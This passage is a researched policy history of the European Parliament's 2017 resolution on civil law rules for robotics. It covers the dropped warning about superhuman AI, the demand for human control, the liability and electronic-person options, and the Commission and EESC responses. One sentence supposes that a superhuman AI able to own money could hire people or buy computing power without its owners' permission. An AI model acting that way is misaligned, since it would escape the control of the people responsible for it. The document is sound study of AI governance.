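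The update clause is harder to trace. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 19 amendments by the rapporteur to her own draft. One of them apparently removed the clause from paragraph 25, since another inserts the same words into the list of liability options, at the point on electronic persons. Kallas rewrote paragraph 25 so that the law would adapt once autonomous robots were technologically mature, and added guidelines and codes of conduct. The adopted paragraph 51 includes the guidelines and codes in her words, but the resolution contains neither her version of the update clause nor Delvaux's. The Parliament therefore asked for a law covering the next 10 to 15 years without asking for it to be revised later.

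### Who wrote the demand for control

Paragraph 3 of the resolution opens with the principle that robots should complement human capabilities and not replace them, which comes from the industry committee's opinion, for which Kallas was rapporteur. In the middle, the Parliament considers it essential to guarantee human control over intelligent machines at all times. This wording is taken unaltered from amendment 161, whose signatories included Daniela Aiuto and Tiziana Beghin of the Five Star Movement. The paragraph ends with a warning about emotional bonds between robots and vulnerable people.

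Their neighbouring amendments suggest what they meant by control. They proposed indicators to show users in real time what a machine was doing, a "black box" to record the logic behind its decisions, and a rule that responsibility must always lie with a human. These measures would help an operator follow a machine's work or an investigator reconstruct an accident. None of them mentions AI that surpasses human intellect, though the phrase "at all times" is broad enough to include it.

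More than one party supported human control. In its November 2016 opinion, the employment committee called for design processes that ensure human control and make robots' actions reversible. It also listed obstacles that AI regulators would face. Developers may work out of sight, and their teams may be spread over several countries. They may assemble a system from existing parts whose combined effects become clear only afterwards, and the finished system may be harder to understand than older technology. The resolution did not include this practical account of how authorities could lose track of AI.

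The origin of the call for research in paragraph 7 is less certain. Delvaux's draft asked for research programmes with quick checks on their results, to find out the "real risks" of spreading these technologies. Kallas proposed dropping the search for risks and asking instead for closer cooperation between basic and applied research, so that the technologies would spread faster. The adopted text goes against her proposal by requesting research into long-term risks, and the amendments by Delvaux and Marias contain nothing like that request. Another member may have suggested it, or it may have emerged in the negotiations.

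Marias does appear to have influenced the rest of the sentence, which calls for a "structured public dialogue" as soon as possible on the consequences of these technologies. He had proposed the same words in the Legal Affairs Committee and, earlier, in the employment committee, which included them in its opinion. In the internal market committee, he justified a similar request by saying that careless development of robotics and AI could create serious social and economic dangers.

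Members had different long-term risks in mind. In the industry committee, Beghin's examples of "long-term structural risks" were technological unemployment and industrial concentration, according to Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Tiziana BEGHIN related to 2015/2103(INL)*. The environment committee was thinking of long-term moral and ethical implications when it warned, by 61 votes to none, that technology was advancing faster than social systems could respond. Paragraph 7 doesn't define the term, so a research programme based on it could fund a study of how people might lose control of superhuman AI or a study of lorry drivers' job prospects.

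### Less concern or less alarm

These changes can be read in two ways. One is that the Parliament dropped the concern. The committee kept the recital's forecast but cut the danger that followed, which is hard to explain as mere shortening. It also removed the update clause. Delvaux's draft "calls for" the creation of a European agency, while the resolution only "asks the Commission to consider" it. Four recitals in the committee report include a wish not to hinder innovation, which none of Delvaux's did. Members with other worries proposed most of the new passages on control and research, which might well be in the resolution even if Delvaux had never written the warning.

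On the other reading, members removed the warning but still addressed the risk. The draft had no general demand for human control. The resolution has one among its operative paragraphs, with no time limit, and another paragraph requesting research into long-term risks. Somebody who took superhuman AI seriously could reasonably prefer those two paragraphs to a frightening sentence in the preamble. Some long-term worry also remained in the recitals. Recital G, which began as a proposal by Dzhambazki, refers to "a variety of concerns" about the effects of autonomous machines on society. Dzhambazki had described machines with the capacity to think, which the committee changed to a capacity "to be trained".

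The result was a remedy without the warning, though nobody is known to have intended this. Control over intelligent machines at all times must include control over machines cleverer than their makers, whatever Aiuto and Beghin had in mind. The Commission could have cited paragraph 7 as grounds for funding research on the danger described in the warning that the committee had cut.

Paragraph 3 is a thin remedy, though, because it requires human control without saying how to keep it. The annex does contain some practical means, such as reversibility and kill switches, but Delvaux had put them in the draft alongside the warning, so they were not a replacement for it. The committee also removed the only explanation of why control might be hard to keep, and without that explanation a reader could easily take paragraph 3 for a statement of the obvious.

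## Liability for robots and the proposal for electronic persons

Delvaux wanted the new law to deal first with cases where a robot hurts somebody and nobody has to pay compensation, a more ordinary danger than the one in recital I. She listed six possible solutions, one of which was to give robots a legal status of their own as electronic persons. The committee cut almost all of her warning about superhuman AI but kept all six solutions, with changes that moved responsibility back towards people.

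### The gap in the law

In 2016, the victim of an accident with a robot could seek compensation in two main ways. One was to show that an owner, user or manufacturer could have foreseen and avoided the robot's harmful behaviour. The other was to claim under the 1985 product liability directive, which made producers pay for damage from defective products even if they had been careful. For this, the victim had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

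Fault-based liability and product liability can both fail when a robot learns, as Delvaux argued in her draft report, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). Suppose a hospital's delivery robot spends a year learning the quickest routes, then starts cutting a blind corner and knocks a patient down. It is hard to find anyone at fault, because no engineer programmed the shortcut and the hospital had no reason to expect it. It is also hard to call the robot defective, because the manufacturer sold it to find quicker routes. Delvaux wrote that such robots would learn from "their own, variable experience" and act in ways that nobody could foresee. Two identical robots could therefore behave differently after a year of use.

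The gap in the directive was real, but smaller than the recitals suggest. Delvaux wrote that the directive could cover only "manufacturing defects", and the European Parliament kept the phrase. But the directive defines a defect more broadly, as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court might well find that patients are entitled to expect robots not to run them down, whatever the robots have learned. An injured patient would still have trouble with the evidence, most of which is in software and records that the manufacturer controls. The manufacturer could also escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on the market, and that defence is stronger for a machine that changes after its sale.

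Committee members disagreed about how well existing liability rules covered robots. Therese Comodini Cachia, a shadow rapporteur, proposed a recital reporting the view of researchers and innovators that it might be too early for any liability framework, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Therese COMODINI CACHIA related to 2015/2103(INL)*. The adopted resolution omits that recital but includes another of hers, which states that the existing rules on defective products and harmful use apply to robots. In the next recital, the Parliament states that the traditional rules "will not suffice" when a robot can take autonomous decisions. Comodini Cachia had proposed "may not suffice", which would have made the two recitals easier to reconcile.

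Comodini Cachia had more success in changing the conclusion that Delvaux drew from the gap. Delvaux had called for rules on how far a machine could be responsible for its own acts, "partly or entirely", and thought it increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status. The adopted recital closely follows Comodini Cachia's amendment and raises the question of whether the ordinary rules are enough, or whether new ones should clarify the liability of "various actors" when nobody can trace the cause to a particular person.

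Delvaux saw a similar problem in contract law, which had no rules for machines that choose a trading partner, negotiate terms and conclude the deal. If a hospital's stock-keeping robot orders 10,000 pairs of gloves instead of 1,000, the supplier wants to know whether there is a contract and with whom. This is probably why she wanted electronic personality to cover robots that deal independently with third parties, as well as robots that cause damage.

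Simpler tools could close some of the gap. In its opinion, annexed to the European Parliament's committee report, the transport committee asked for liability rules that addressed the burden of proof and clearly divided responsibility between designers, component makers, assemblers, service providers and users. It distinguished automated vehicles, whose drivers must keep watching the road and remain responsible, from autonomous vehicles, which need no supervision. It thought only autonomous vehicles needed new liability rules. The annex to the adopted resolution recommends access to a robot's source code, input data and construction details after an accident. Delvaux had asked only for the source code. Max Andersson proposed adding the input data and construction details, as Parltrack's *Activities of Max ANDERSSON related to 2015/2103(INL)* shows.

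### Strict liability becomes one option of two

Paragraph 27 of Delvaux's draft offered a more direct remedy by making strict liability the rule for damage caused by robots. The patient in the hospital corridor would have had to prove only the injury and that the robot caused it. The paragraph did not specify who would pay, but in a recital Delvaux suggested starting with whoever was best placed to insure. Critics of such a rule usually object that manufacturers pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and so raise their prices or stay out of the market.

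She then withdrew the rule herself. Her amendments, which Parltrack lists, asked the Commission to evaluate in depth whether to use strict liability or a "risk management approach". The second approach places liability on the person who can minimise the risks and deal with the consequences, whether or not that person was negligent. In the hospital, that could be the manufacturer, which can update the software, or the hospital, which decides where the robot may drive. The Parliament adopted her new wording almost unchanged as paragraphs 53 to 55. Kaja Kallas and Angel Dzhambazki had proposed deleting paragraph 27, so Delvaux may have been trying to keep strict liability at least as a possibility.

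This change affects the case for electronic persons, because if a human or company is always liable without proof of fault or defect, there is little need to make the robot a defendant. By leaving the choice open, the Parliament also left open how much a new legal status would be needed.

### How the six options could fit together

Paragraph 31 of the draft lists six options, (a) to (f), and paragraph 59 of the adopted resolution contains altered versions of all six. The European Parliament's committee report had a seventh, on collective claims by consumers, which the adopted text omits. Nobody set the options out as one scheme, but together they would work rather like the rules for limited companies.

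The scheme would start with registration. In paragraph 2, the European Parliament calls for a Union-wide registration system for advanced robots, but only "where relevant and necessary for specific categories", a qualification Kallas had proposed in similar words. The Commission would decide which robots needed registering. Axel Voss wanted the idea only to be considered, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Dzhambazki preferred to wait until robots were sophisticated enough, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)*.

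Under option (a), the producer or owner would then take out compulsory insurance. Delvaux modelled this on car insurance but noted that car insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas an autonomous robot has no driver. She suggested that producers should insure the robots they make. According to Parltrack, Kallas replaced this with insurance that takes account of "all potential responsibilities in the chain", which might include those of a sensor maker, a programmer, an owner and a trainer. In the adopted annex, Parliament still suggested insurance by the producer, so the annex does not quite match paragraph 57.

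Option (b), a compensation fund, would cover damage that insurance did not. In Delvaux's draft, the fund had a second purpose, which was to receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. A translation robot's fees, for example, could have gone toward compensation for damage it later caused. The Parliament removed this second purpose but left the words "not only" in front of the first, so the adopted text says the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation without saying what else it would do. Delvaux and Comodini Cachia had each tabled an amendment that apparently just deleted words from this option, so Delvaux may have reconsidered letting the fund receive robots' earnings.

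Under option (c), people who paid into the fund would get limited liability. The draft capped victims' claims for property damage at the amount in the fund but did not cap other claims, such as those for injury. The adopted version extends limited liability to people who jointly take out insurance, an idea from Comodini Cachia, and drops the distinction between property damage and other claims.

Option (d) would have the Commission choose between a general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate one for each category, and between a single payment when a robot goes on the market and regular payments during its life. A general fund could more easily cover the damage from a large accident, but makers of safe robots would subsidise makers of dangerous ones. A single payment is simple to collect, but somebody has to set the amount before anyone knows what the robot will learn. Elsewhere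 in the list, Delvaux wrote of "a robot and its fund", which sounds more like a fund for each individual robot.

Option (e) is a public register where anyone could use a robot's registration number to look up the kind of fund behind it, the limit on property claims and the names of the contributors. It resembles a company register, where a supplier can check a firm's capital before giving it credit. A supplier negotiating with a robot could use it in the same way, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot would have had no chance to check the register beforehand.

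Option (f), the electronic person, would complete the scheme by making the robot itself liable for the damage. The fund and the insurance would pay what the robot owed, as capital and insurance do for a company, because the robot would otherwise have no money.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a care robot has learned over two years that its owner sleeps better in a warm room. One night it moves an electric heater too close to the curtains and starts a fire. The fire causes 40,000 euros of damage to a neighbour's flat and injures the neighbour, who claims 150,000 euros for the injury. The robot's own compensation fund holds 25,000 euros. Nobody has insurance, but the manufacturer can afford to pay. The neighbour can prove the damage and its cause, but not that the robot was defective or that anyone was at fault.

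| Rule | Manufacturer pays | Fund pays | Neighbour bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive, no defect proved | €0 | €0 | €190,000 |
| Strict liability, as in draft paragraph 27 | €190,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Strict liability with the property cap in draft paragraph 31(c) | €150,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 |
| Electronic person as the only defendant | €0 | €25,000 | €165,000 |

Under strict liability, the neighbour recovers the full loss, provided the manufacturer stays in business. Under the draft's cap, the neighbour still recovers the whole injury claim from the manufacturer but loses the 15,000 euros of property damage that the fund cannot cover. The table is based on the assumption that the fund pays only property claims, which Delvaux did not specify. If the fund were divided between property and injury claims in proportion to their size, about 5,300 euros would go to property, and the neighbour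 would bear about 34,700 euros.

The neighbour is worst off under the new rules if the electronic person replaces the manufacturer as defendant, because a court can award 190,000 euros but the neighbour can collect only what the robot has. Delvaux did not say whether the new status would replace human liability or add to it. If the manufacturer remained liable for injury, the result would be the same as under the property cap.

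Both versions of the text guard against the worst result. Under paragraph 26 of the draft, which became paragraph 52 of the adopted text, a future law should not restrict the damages a victim can recover just because a "non-human agent" caused the harm. This rule excludes property damage but covers injury, so it would be hard to reconcile with a legal limit on the neighbour's injury claim, including under the adopted option (c), which no longer exempts injury from the cap. Kallas and Dzhambazki both tried to delete the rule. It protects the size of the claim but does not provide money to pay it.

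Insurance would provide the money for compensation. If the law required cover of 200,000 euros for each care robot, the insurer could pay the neighbour in full even if the robot were the only defendant. The advantage of the electronic person would then be that the neighbour could sue one obvious party without finding out whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the owner was to blame. But EU rules on motor insurance already let accident victims claim directly from the insurer, without the car being a legal person.

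### Who answers for a robot that taught itself

Paragraph 28 of the draft would also have weakened the neighbour's position. Delvaux wanted liability to depend on how much instruction people had given a robot and how autonomous it was. The greater its autonomy or ability to learn, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be", but a long "education" would increase the responsibility of the robot's "teacher".

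If a court in the invented case attributed 60 per cent of the fire to what the robot had learned by itself, then on one reading of the draft, the humans and companies involved would owe 76,000 euros and the robot 114,000. The robot's fund could pay 25,000 euros of its share, and the neighbour would lose the remaining 89,000. Delvaux's rule therefore created a share of responsibility that belonged to no human, and the electronic person was the obvious candidate to take it. The rule also gave manufacturers an incentive to make robots less predictable, because doing so could reduce their liability.

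The European Parliament dropped the clause on other parties from paragraph 56, which reversed the effect of autonomy on the trainer's responsibility. In the adopted version, greater autonomy increases that responsibility, as longer training does. The paragraph now ends with the statement that, "at least at the present stage", a human and not a robot must be responsible. In the example, some human or company would therefore have to be responsible for the 114,000 euros too.

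It is less clear which person should be liable for harm a robot causes. The Parliament distinguishes skills that come from training from those a robot acquires strictly through its own learning, but names no one responsible for the latter. The trainer might also be a family or a nurse who corrected the robot every day, rather than a firm with insurance. The environment committee had seen a similar danger in medicine and asked that robots under no circumstances increase the liability of doctors who have to use them. It preferred to increase the liability of hospitals or manufacturers.

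Dzhambazki and Comodini Cachia each proposed deleting this paragraph, according to Parltrack. Delvaux replaced "education" with "training", and Kallas also tabled a new version. Parltrack's lists do not mark deletions within a sentence, so it is unclear whether Delvaux or Kallas cut the clause on other parties. The final words about human responsibility do not appear in these four members' amendments, so another member may have proposed them, or they may have emerged in the negotiations.

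### How the electronic person clause changed

Under the draft, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage they cause. Delvaux did not name the rights, but the rest of her list suggests financial ones, such as holding a fund and receiving payment. She also wanted to apply electronic personality wherever robots make smart autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

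The adopted clause is more cautious on each point. The European Parliament proposed creating the new status "in the long run", removed the reference to rights and obligations, and described electronic persons only as "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Electronic personality would only "possibly" apply to robots' autonomous decisions and dealings with third parties.

Removing the word "rights" may have changed less than it seems to. For an electronic person to pay compensation, the law would have to let it own money or have someone hold money on its behalf. But the adopted clause narrows the purpose of the status to compensation, and it gives less support to anyone arguing for other rights.

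These changes came from the committee, since its report of January 2017 already has the final wording. According to Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article on a bioethics news site, the clause was compromise amendment 47, one of 64 that the committee adopted on 12 January. It is not known who drafted it, but three earlier proposals pointed the same way:

- Comodini Cachia inserted the word "possibility" twice, so that both the status and its wider use became possibilities. This is probably where "possibly" came from.
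- Kallas wanted the Commission only to assess the positive and negative aspects of a legal status, particularly the ethical challenges and the liability for damage.
- Delvaux added a request to update the law once more autonomous robots became possible. This may have suggested "in the long run", since it also looked beyond the robots of the time.

Dzhambazki wanted to delete options (b) to (e), but Parltrack lists no amendment by him to option (f), the electronic person. If he had succeeded, the text would have kept the electronic person but removed the fund from which it could pay.

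Delvaux's draft asked the Commission to explore the implications of "all possible legal solutions", including electronic persons, when it carried out an impact assessment, the study of likely effects that comes before a proposed law. The Parliament asked it to "explore, analyse and consider" them. Neither text asked the Commission to create electronic persons, and it could have met the request in full by studying the idea and rejecting it. The Legal Affairs Committee's own study, *European civil law rules in robotics*, rejected legal personality for robots, and the EU's new product liability directive of 2024 does not include it.

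Neither version proposed human rights for robots. Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reports her reply when critics attacked the idea in 2018. She said that the Parliament had never intended this and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences. She was right about the request, though her own phrase "specific rights and obligations" had made it easier to misunderstand.

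On the day of the committee vote, Silicon Republic (2017) reported that members had approved an assurance that sophisticated robots would be classified as electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations". But the committee had just dropped those words, and it had given no assurance. The mistake is understandable because the approved text was not yet public. Out-Law, a legal news service, told its readers this and said it was quoting from the draft.

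### No link to superhuman AI

Neither Delvaux nor the Parliament connected electronic persons with AI that surpasses human intellect. The warning is in the draft's introduction, and the question of legal status comes ten recitals later, under the heading of liability. The reason given there for raising the question is robots' autonomy, which Delvaux defined as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence".

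Autonomy in this sense is different from intelligence. A robot lawnmower can work alone without being clever, while a chess program that beats every human does nothing until somebody starts a game. A robot could therefore qualify as an electronic person long before AI surpassed people. A superhuman program in a data centre might never qualify, because the report's definition of a smart robot requires a physical body. Andersson tried and failed to extend the definition to autonomous software.

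The closest link between superhuman AI and electronic persons is their timing. The adopted resolution places the first "in the long-term" and the second "in the long run", but neither clause refers to the other, so the similar wording does not establish that they describe the same future. Delvaux's amendment to option (f) mentioned robots "whose degree of autonomy is higher than what is reasonably predictable" in the same sentence as electronic persons. That addition concerned autonomy, not superhuman intelligence, and the adopted clause does not include it.

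Liability rules could do little about the danger in recital I, because compensation depends on functioning courts and on damage that somebody can afford to pay for. A machine that could own money and make contracts might even be harder to control if it were cleverer than its owners, since it could hire people or buy computing power without their permission. Delvaux did not discuss this possibility.

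Andersson, who had hosted Häggström's talk on AI risk, came nearest to combining legal status with control. In amendment 164, listed by Parltrack, he asked for research on the "possible long-term risks" of AI and robotics and on ways to mitigate or avoid them. This is almost certainly the origin of the research request in paragraph 7, where the Parliament added opportunities and left out mitigation. In amendment 354 he proposed adding an option directly after the electronic person that would require certain robots and AI appliances to stop safely whenever their producer or owner decided, "thereby enabling human control". In the same amendment he asked the Commission to consider how a smart robot could break off contact with other machines. The adopted paragraph 59 does not include this option, although the voluntary licence for designers recommends kill switches.

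## The plenary vote, the press and the Commission's answer, 2017

The Legal Affairs Committee approved its report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Members of the full Parliament then had five weeks to try to restore Delvaux's warning, but no one asked for this in the plenary debate, where speakers argued about jobs, a basic income and the legal status of robots. Parliament adopted the sentence on AI surpassing human intellect without a separate recorded vote.

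### Kill switches and an "apocalyptic scenario"

On the day of the committee vote, the news agency AFP published *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017). AFP began by saying that members had "passed a resolution", and explained further down that only the committee had voted. It described the kill switch as a way to shut down a robot at the smallest sign of danger and listed it first among the EU rules that members wanted, although in the committee report it is one line in a voluntary licence for designers.

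AFP also quoted Delvaux's remark to the news site EurActiv that "humanity could face the apocalyptic scenario where robots turn on their human masters". The condition that this could happen without such rules is in AFP's words, not hers. The remark goes further than recital I of her draft, which described a challenge to human control but did not imply that machines would be hostile. It appeared just as the committee approved a text that mentions no such danger, so AFP's readers could easily have thought the report was written to prevent a robot revolt.

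It is hard to tell how seriously she meant it. She had said nothing similar in her two long interviews of 2016. In the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, *Robots* (2017), she spoke more mildly of ensuring that robots "are and will remain in the service of humans".

### The debate of 15 February

About 40 members spoke in the debate, according to the Polish edition of the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). Delvaux opened by saying that robots were no longer science fiction, that nobody wanted to treat them as human beings, and that she supported the European robotics industry. She then discussed liability, test zones, data protection (which she called the greatest challenge) and employment. She asked members to take anxiety about work seriously, but did not mention AI overtaking people.

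Five of the seven members who had signed amendments to recital I spoke, but none discussed the recital. Axel Voss said that the legal system was not ready for algorithms that replace human skills. Notis Marias talked about robot sales and the concentration of wealth, and Angel Dzhambazki about what insurance and a new agency would cost consumers. Kaja Kallas came closest to the subject but dismissed it, saying that people who think of robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* "get it wrong" because robots are already here and helping. Max Andersson, Häggström's host, did not speak.

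Two others did raise superhuman AI. Laura Ferrara, shadow rapporteur for the Eurosceptic EFDD group, said that the possibility of AI surpassing human intelligence called for ethical reflection. But none of her examples required such an AI. They were bionic implants, military drones, and a driverless car that must choose between its passenger and a group of people at the roadside.

Gilles Lebreton, of the far-right ENF group, told the chamber that robots would surpass human intellect in the near future. This was more definite than any version of the text, since even Delvaux's draft used only "could". But in response he proposed only ethical principles, such as respect for privacy and human freedom. Following the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, he also held that human beings have a spiritual existence that no artificial intelligence could match. The two beliefs are compatible, since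 a machine could outthink people without having a soul, but the second doesn't help anyone control such a machine.

Lidia Senra Rodríguez, of the left-wing GUE/NGL group, was the only member to cite recital I by its letter, in a written statement. She argued that because people create AI, it will not be neutral and will serve the ruling classes. She wanted limits on how far and for what purposes anyone may use it, so that a few people could not dominate the world. Her concern was who would control the machines, whereas Delvaux had feared that nobody would. Senra Rodríguez seems to have assumed that whoever builds an AI keeps control of it, an assumption the recital had questioned.

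Karima Delli, a French Green, asked how anyone could be sure that a human could take back control of a self-driving car or drone at the slightest problem. She said manufacturers might cheat in safety tests as they had in pollution tests. Her examples were cars and drones, but she asked for the precautionary principle on behalf of "the whole of humanity". Michał Boni wanted it to be possible to register and monitor all artificial intelligence, not just robots, but he thought it too early for strong regulation.

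Several liberals found the report too frightening even after the committee's cuts. Jasenko Selimovic called it "sometimes fearful" but supported it. Dita Charanzová wanted legislators to deal only with robots that already existed. She said the benefits, which she put at more than a trillion euros by 2025, far outweighed any risks. She was probably thinking of the passages on jobs, since she went on to reject fears about jobs.

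Electronic persons drew much more criticism than superhuman AI did. At least nine speakers, from the Greens to the far right, objected to the idea. Lebreton and Marijana Petir, a Croatian Christian Democrat, thought the status would free manufacturers from responsibility. Jiří Pospíšil said that European law had managed with natural and legal persons for two thousand years. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, compared the report to a pulp novel and read out the clause on electronic persons as though the Parliament were ordering their creation. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Socialist, replied that companies have legal personality too and asked whether he had read the report.

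Delvaux told the critics at the end that the report only asked the Commission to study the idea, a detail Gericke had left out when quoting it. She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas that scholars were already publishing in books.

### The vote of 16 February

The Parliament adopted the resolution the next day by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Its press release, reproduced in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*, gives these figures, as does Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The Parliament's legislative database instead gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats this. The Parliament's minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 28 roll-call votes on the report, of which only the last was on the whole resolution. The figure of 396 is almost certainly right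 for that vote, and the database may show the result of one of the other 27.

The difference matters a little, because the request needed 376 votes and so had only 20 to spare.

The roll-call votes on separate passages also show which ones members cared about enough to vote on by name. Eleven were on recitals, but none was on recital Q, which concerns AI surpassing human intellect. Four were on the ethical principles in the annex, including the principle that robots should not harm people. Members also held a roll call on one half of paragraph 3, which contains the demand for human control over intelligent machines, and they kept the demand.

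Gericke urged members to support amendments 4 to 8, and Petir also asked for votes against a legal status for robots. Amendment 4 lapsed after four members withdrew their signatures, leaving it with fewer than the required 38. Amendment 8 would have deleted a clause, almost certainly the one on electronic persons, and it must have failed, since that clause is in the adopted resolution. Parltrack's breakdown shows that the vote on the deletion did not follow party lines. Twelve German Greens and 18 Polish conservatives voted for it. German members of the centre-right EPP favoured it by 16 to 12, while their Polish colleagues opposed it by 20 to 1. Among the Socialists, the Germans opposed it by 21 to 2 and the Italians favoured it by 17 to 4.

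### The robot tax and the basic income

The plenary made its main cuts in the passages on work. It removed a recital that raised the possibility of taxing robots' work, or charging a fee for using and maintaining them, to fund support and retraining for people who lose their jobs. Boni and Kallas had spoken against new taxes, and Kallas thought a robot tax would drive engineers out of Europe. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the robotics industry welcomed the decision.

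The other cut was in paragraph 44. The EPP and the liberals asked Parliament to vote on it in two parts. Parliament kept the first part, which asks the Commission to study how different scenarios for robotics and AI would affect social security systems. It deleted the second, which called for a broad debate on new models of employment and on the future of tax and welfare systems, including the "possible introduction" of a general basic income.

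Guillaume Balas, a French Socialist who supported the passage, had said that the report did not oblige anyone to adopt a basic income, only to think about it. His colleague Virginie Rozière quoted Elon Musk, who had said two days earlier that some form of universal income would become necessary as robots outdid people at more and more tasks. She did not mention that Musk had also warned that AI could threaten human existence. Pospíšil objected that a basic income had nothing to do with civil law. The report's title supported his objection, but the same objection applied to much of the ethical annex.

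Delvaux was bitter about the result. In the press release she said that a "right-wing coalition of ALDE, EPP and ECR" had ignored possible harm to the job market and refused an open-minded debate. In January she had told an interviewer for the European Parliament (2017) that if many people lost their jobs to robots, society would have to guarantee them a decent life. She did not complain that her warning about human survival had been dropped.

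The European Parliament's *Civielrechtelijke bepalingen over robotica* (2017) records three members' spoken explanations of their votes, given after the result. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Socialist, said that the Parliament had begun a discussion of "the future of mankind", but he then turned to liability and insurance. Alex Mayer, a British Socialist, had met a robot and consulted experts at Cranfield University, and she wanted the law to keep up with technology. Branislav Škripek, a Slovak conservative, feared that transhumanism was becoming law and objected to giving human rights to artificial intelligence. He also wanted a guarantee that there would always be a human decision behind the process.

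### How the errors spread

Škripek was objecting to something the resolution does not contain. The mistake had circulated since Silicon Republic's report on the committee vote in January. The EPP Group tried to correct it in *AI* (2017), a statement issued on the morning of the plenary vote. In it, Therese Comodini Cachia referred to "the sensations reported in the past months" and insisted that robots are not human and never will be. But Delvaux was still correcting the mistake in 2018.

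Reports of the deletions exaggerated in a similar way, presenting ideas that the Parliament might have examined as measures it had considered adopting. Digital Watch's *European Parliament votes against universal basic income* describes the rejected passage as a proposal to introduce a basic income, although the passage had asked for a debate. Insurance Journal wrote of a proposal to impose a robot tax, although the tax appeared only in a recital.

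The draft's warning is also easy to mistake for part of the adopted resolution, because it is more quotable than the sentence that replaced it and the two texts share a title. AFP's story shows how the confusion could start. It said that members had passed a resolution and also reported Delvaux's talk of an apocalypse, which a hurried reader would naturally attribute to the resolution. Any later quotation that mentions humanity's control over its own creation, or the survival of the species, comes from a passage in the draft report of May 2016 that the Parliament never adopted.

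### The Commission's answer

Soon after the committee vote, an official presented the Commission's first reaction at a seminar in the Parliament. According to the European Commission's *The future of robotics and artificial intelligence in Europe* (2017), the initiative came "at the right time" and raised important questions. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, gave a fuller answer in the plenary debate. He was responding to the committee report, but the requests in the table also appear in the resolution that the Parliament adopted the next day.

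| Request | Moedas's response |
|---|---|
| A directive on liability for robots | The Commission was consulting on autonomous systems and evaluating the 1985 product liability directive; it would decide later whether new law was needed |
| An ethical framework | He agreed that the values in the EU treaty and the Charter of Fundamental Rights should guide policy |
| More money for robotics research | The SPARC partnership already had €700 million of EU money, which private investment was to raise to €2.8 billion |
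| Research into long-term risks and opportunities | More investment in understanding AI's technical aspects and its effects on society, the economy, fundamental rights and democracy; no mention of long-term risks |
| Closer monitoring of jobs, and help with digital skills | He agreed, and pointed to a skills coalition launched in December 2016 |
| A register of advanced robots and a European agency | No response |
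| Electronic persons as one option to study | No response |
| Human control over intelligent machines at all times | No response |

Moedas praised the report as "crucial" but promised no legislation. He listed EU laws that already applied to robots, including those on machinery, product safety and data protection. He said the Parliament's ideas needed wider consultation and a thorough analysis of their effects. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, was surprised by Moedas's caution. He said that if a hacker stops a self-driving car on the motorway, that is a problem people have today.

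The commissioner was as confident about AI's limits as the draft was in any of its warnings. He described an experiment in which machines read lung cancer scans 50 per cent better than medical experts and missed no cancers, while the experts missed 7 per cent. He concluded that machines would excel at such specific tasks but would "never" be able to relate the whole human body and its different diseases, so doctors would keep that work. He did not explain why machines could never do this. If he was right, the danger in recital I could not arise, and the Commission had no need to prepare for it.

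In February, the Parliament's research service opened a public consultation on behalf of the Legal Affairs Committee, with one questionnaire for the general public and another for experts. The Parliament planned to keep it open until April and publish the results in the autumn. The answers came too late to affect the resolution, but they could still inform a future law. Anyone could choose to take part, so the results are better evidence of what interested people thought than of European opinion as a whole.

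The Commission's formal reply to the resolution, which was due within three months of the vote, has the reference SP(2017)310.

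## The Economic and Social Committee's opinion of May 2017 and its human-in-command approach

The Parliament's resolution had mentioned superhuman AI without naming any danger. Three and a half months later, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) named the end of humanity as a danger in an opinion supported by 90 per cent of the voting members. The committee gave the subject two short paragraphs and complained that superintelligence was drawing attention away from the AI already in use. It proposed an approach it called human-in-command, in which people keep control of machines and also decide whether to use them at all. It rejected electronic persons outright, whereas the Parliament had wanted the Commission to study them.

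### How the opinion came about

The EESC decided to write the opinion on 22 September 2016, after Delvaux's draft report was made public but before the Legal Affairs Committee amended it. The rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, was a former lawyer from the Netherlands and a member of the Workers' Group, which represents trade unions. The EESC's section for the single market approved her text on 4 May 2017, and the plenary adopted it on 31 May by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The Official Journal published it on 31 August.

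Muller apparently wrote in Dutch. The section's version, the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), closely matches the adopted opinion, published in the Polish edition of the Official Journal as the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017). The plenary therefore left her position on superintelligence and the legal status of robots unchanged.

The opinion covers eleven areas in which AI raises concerns for society.

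| Area | Main request or concern |
|---|---|
| Ethics | A single global code for developing, deploying and using AI |
| Safety | No use of AI until it meets specific safety requirements, including for unfamiliar and unpredictable situations |
| Privacy | Checks on whether people can still give informed consent to the use of their data |
| Transparency | Systems whose workings people can understand, check and explain afterwards |
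| Work | A joint forecast by the EU, governments, employers and unions of which sectors AI will affect, and when |
| Education and skills | Training in digital skills and in skills that AI will not take over |
| Equality and inclusion | Concern that five American companies control most AI development |
| Law | A review of 39 EU laws and other texts; no legal personality for robots or AI |
| Governance and democracy | Concern about filter bubbles, fake news and the use of AI to influence voters |
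| Warfare | Support for a ban on autonomous weapons, and UN talks on AI in cyberwar |
| Superintelligence | Human control over machines at all times |

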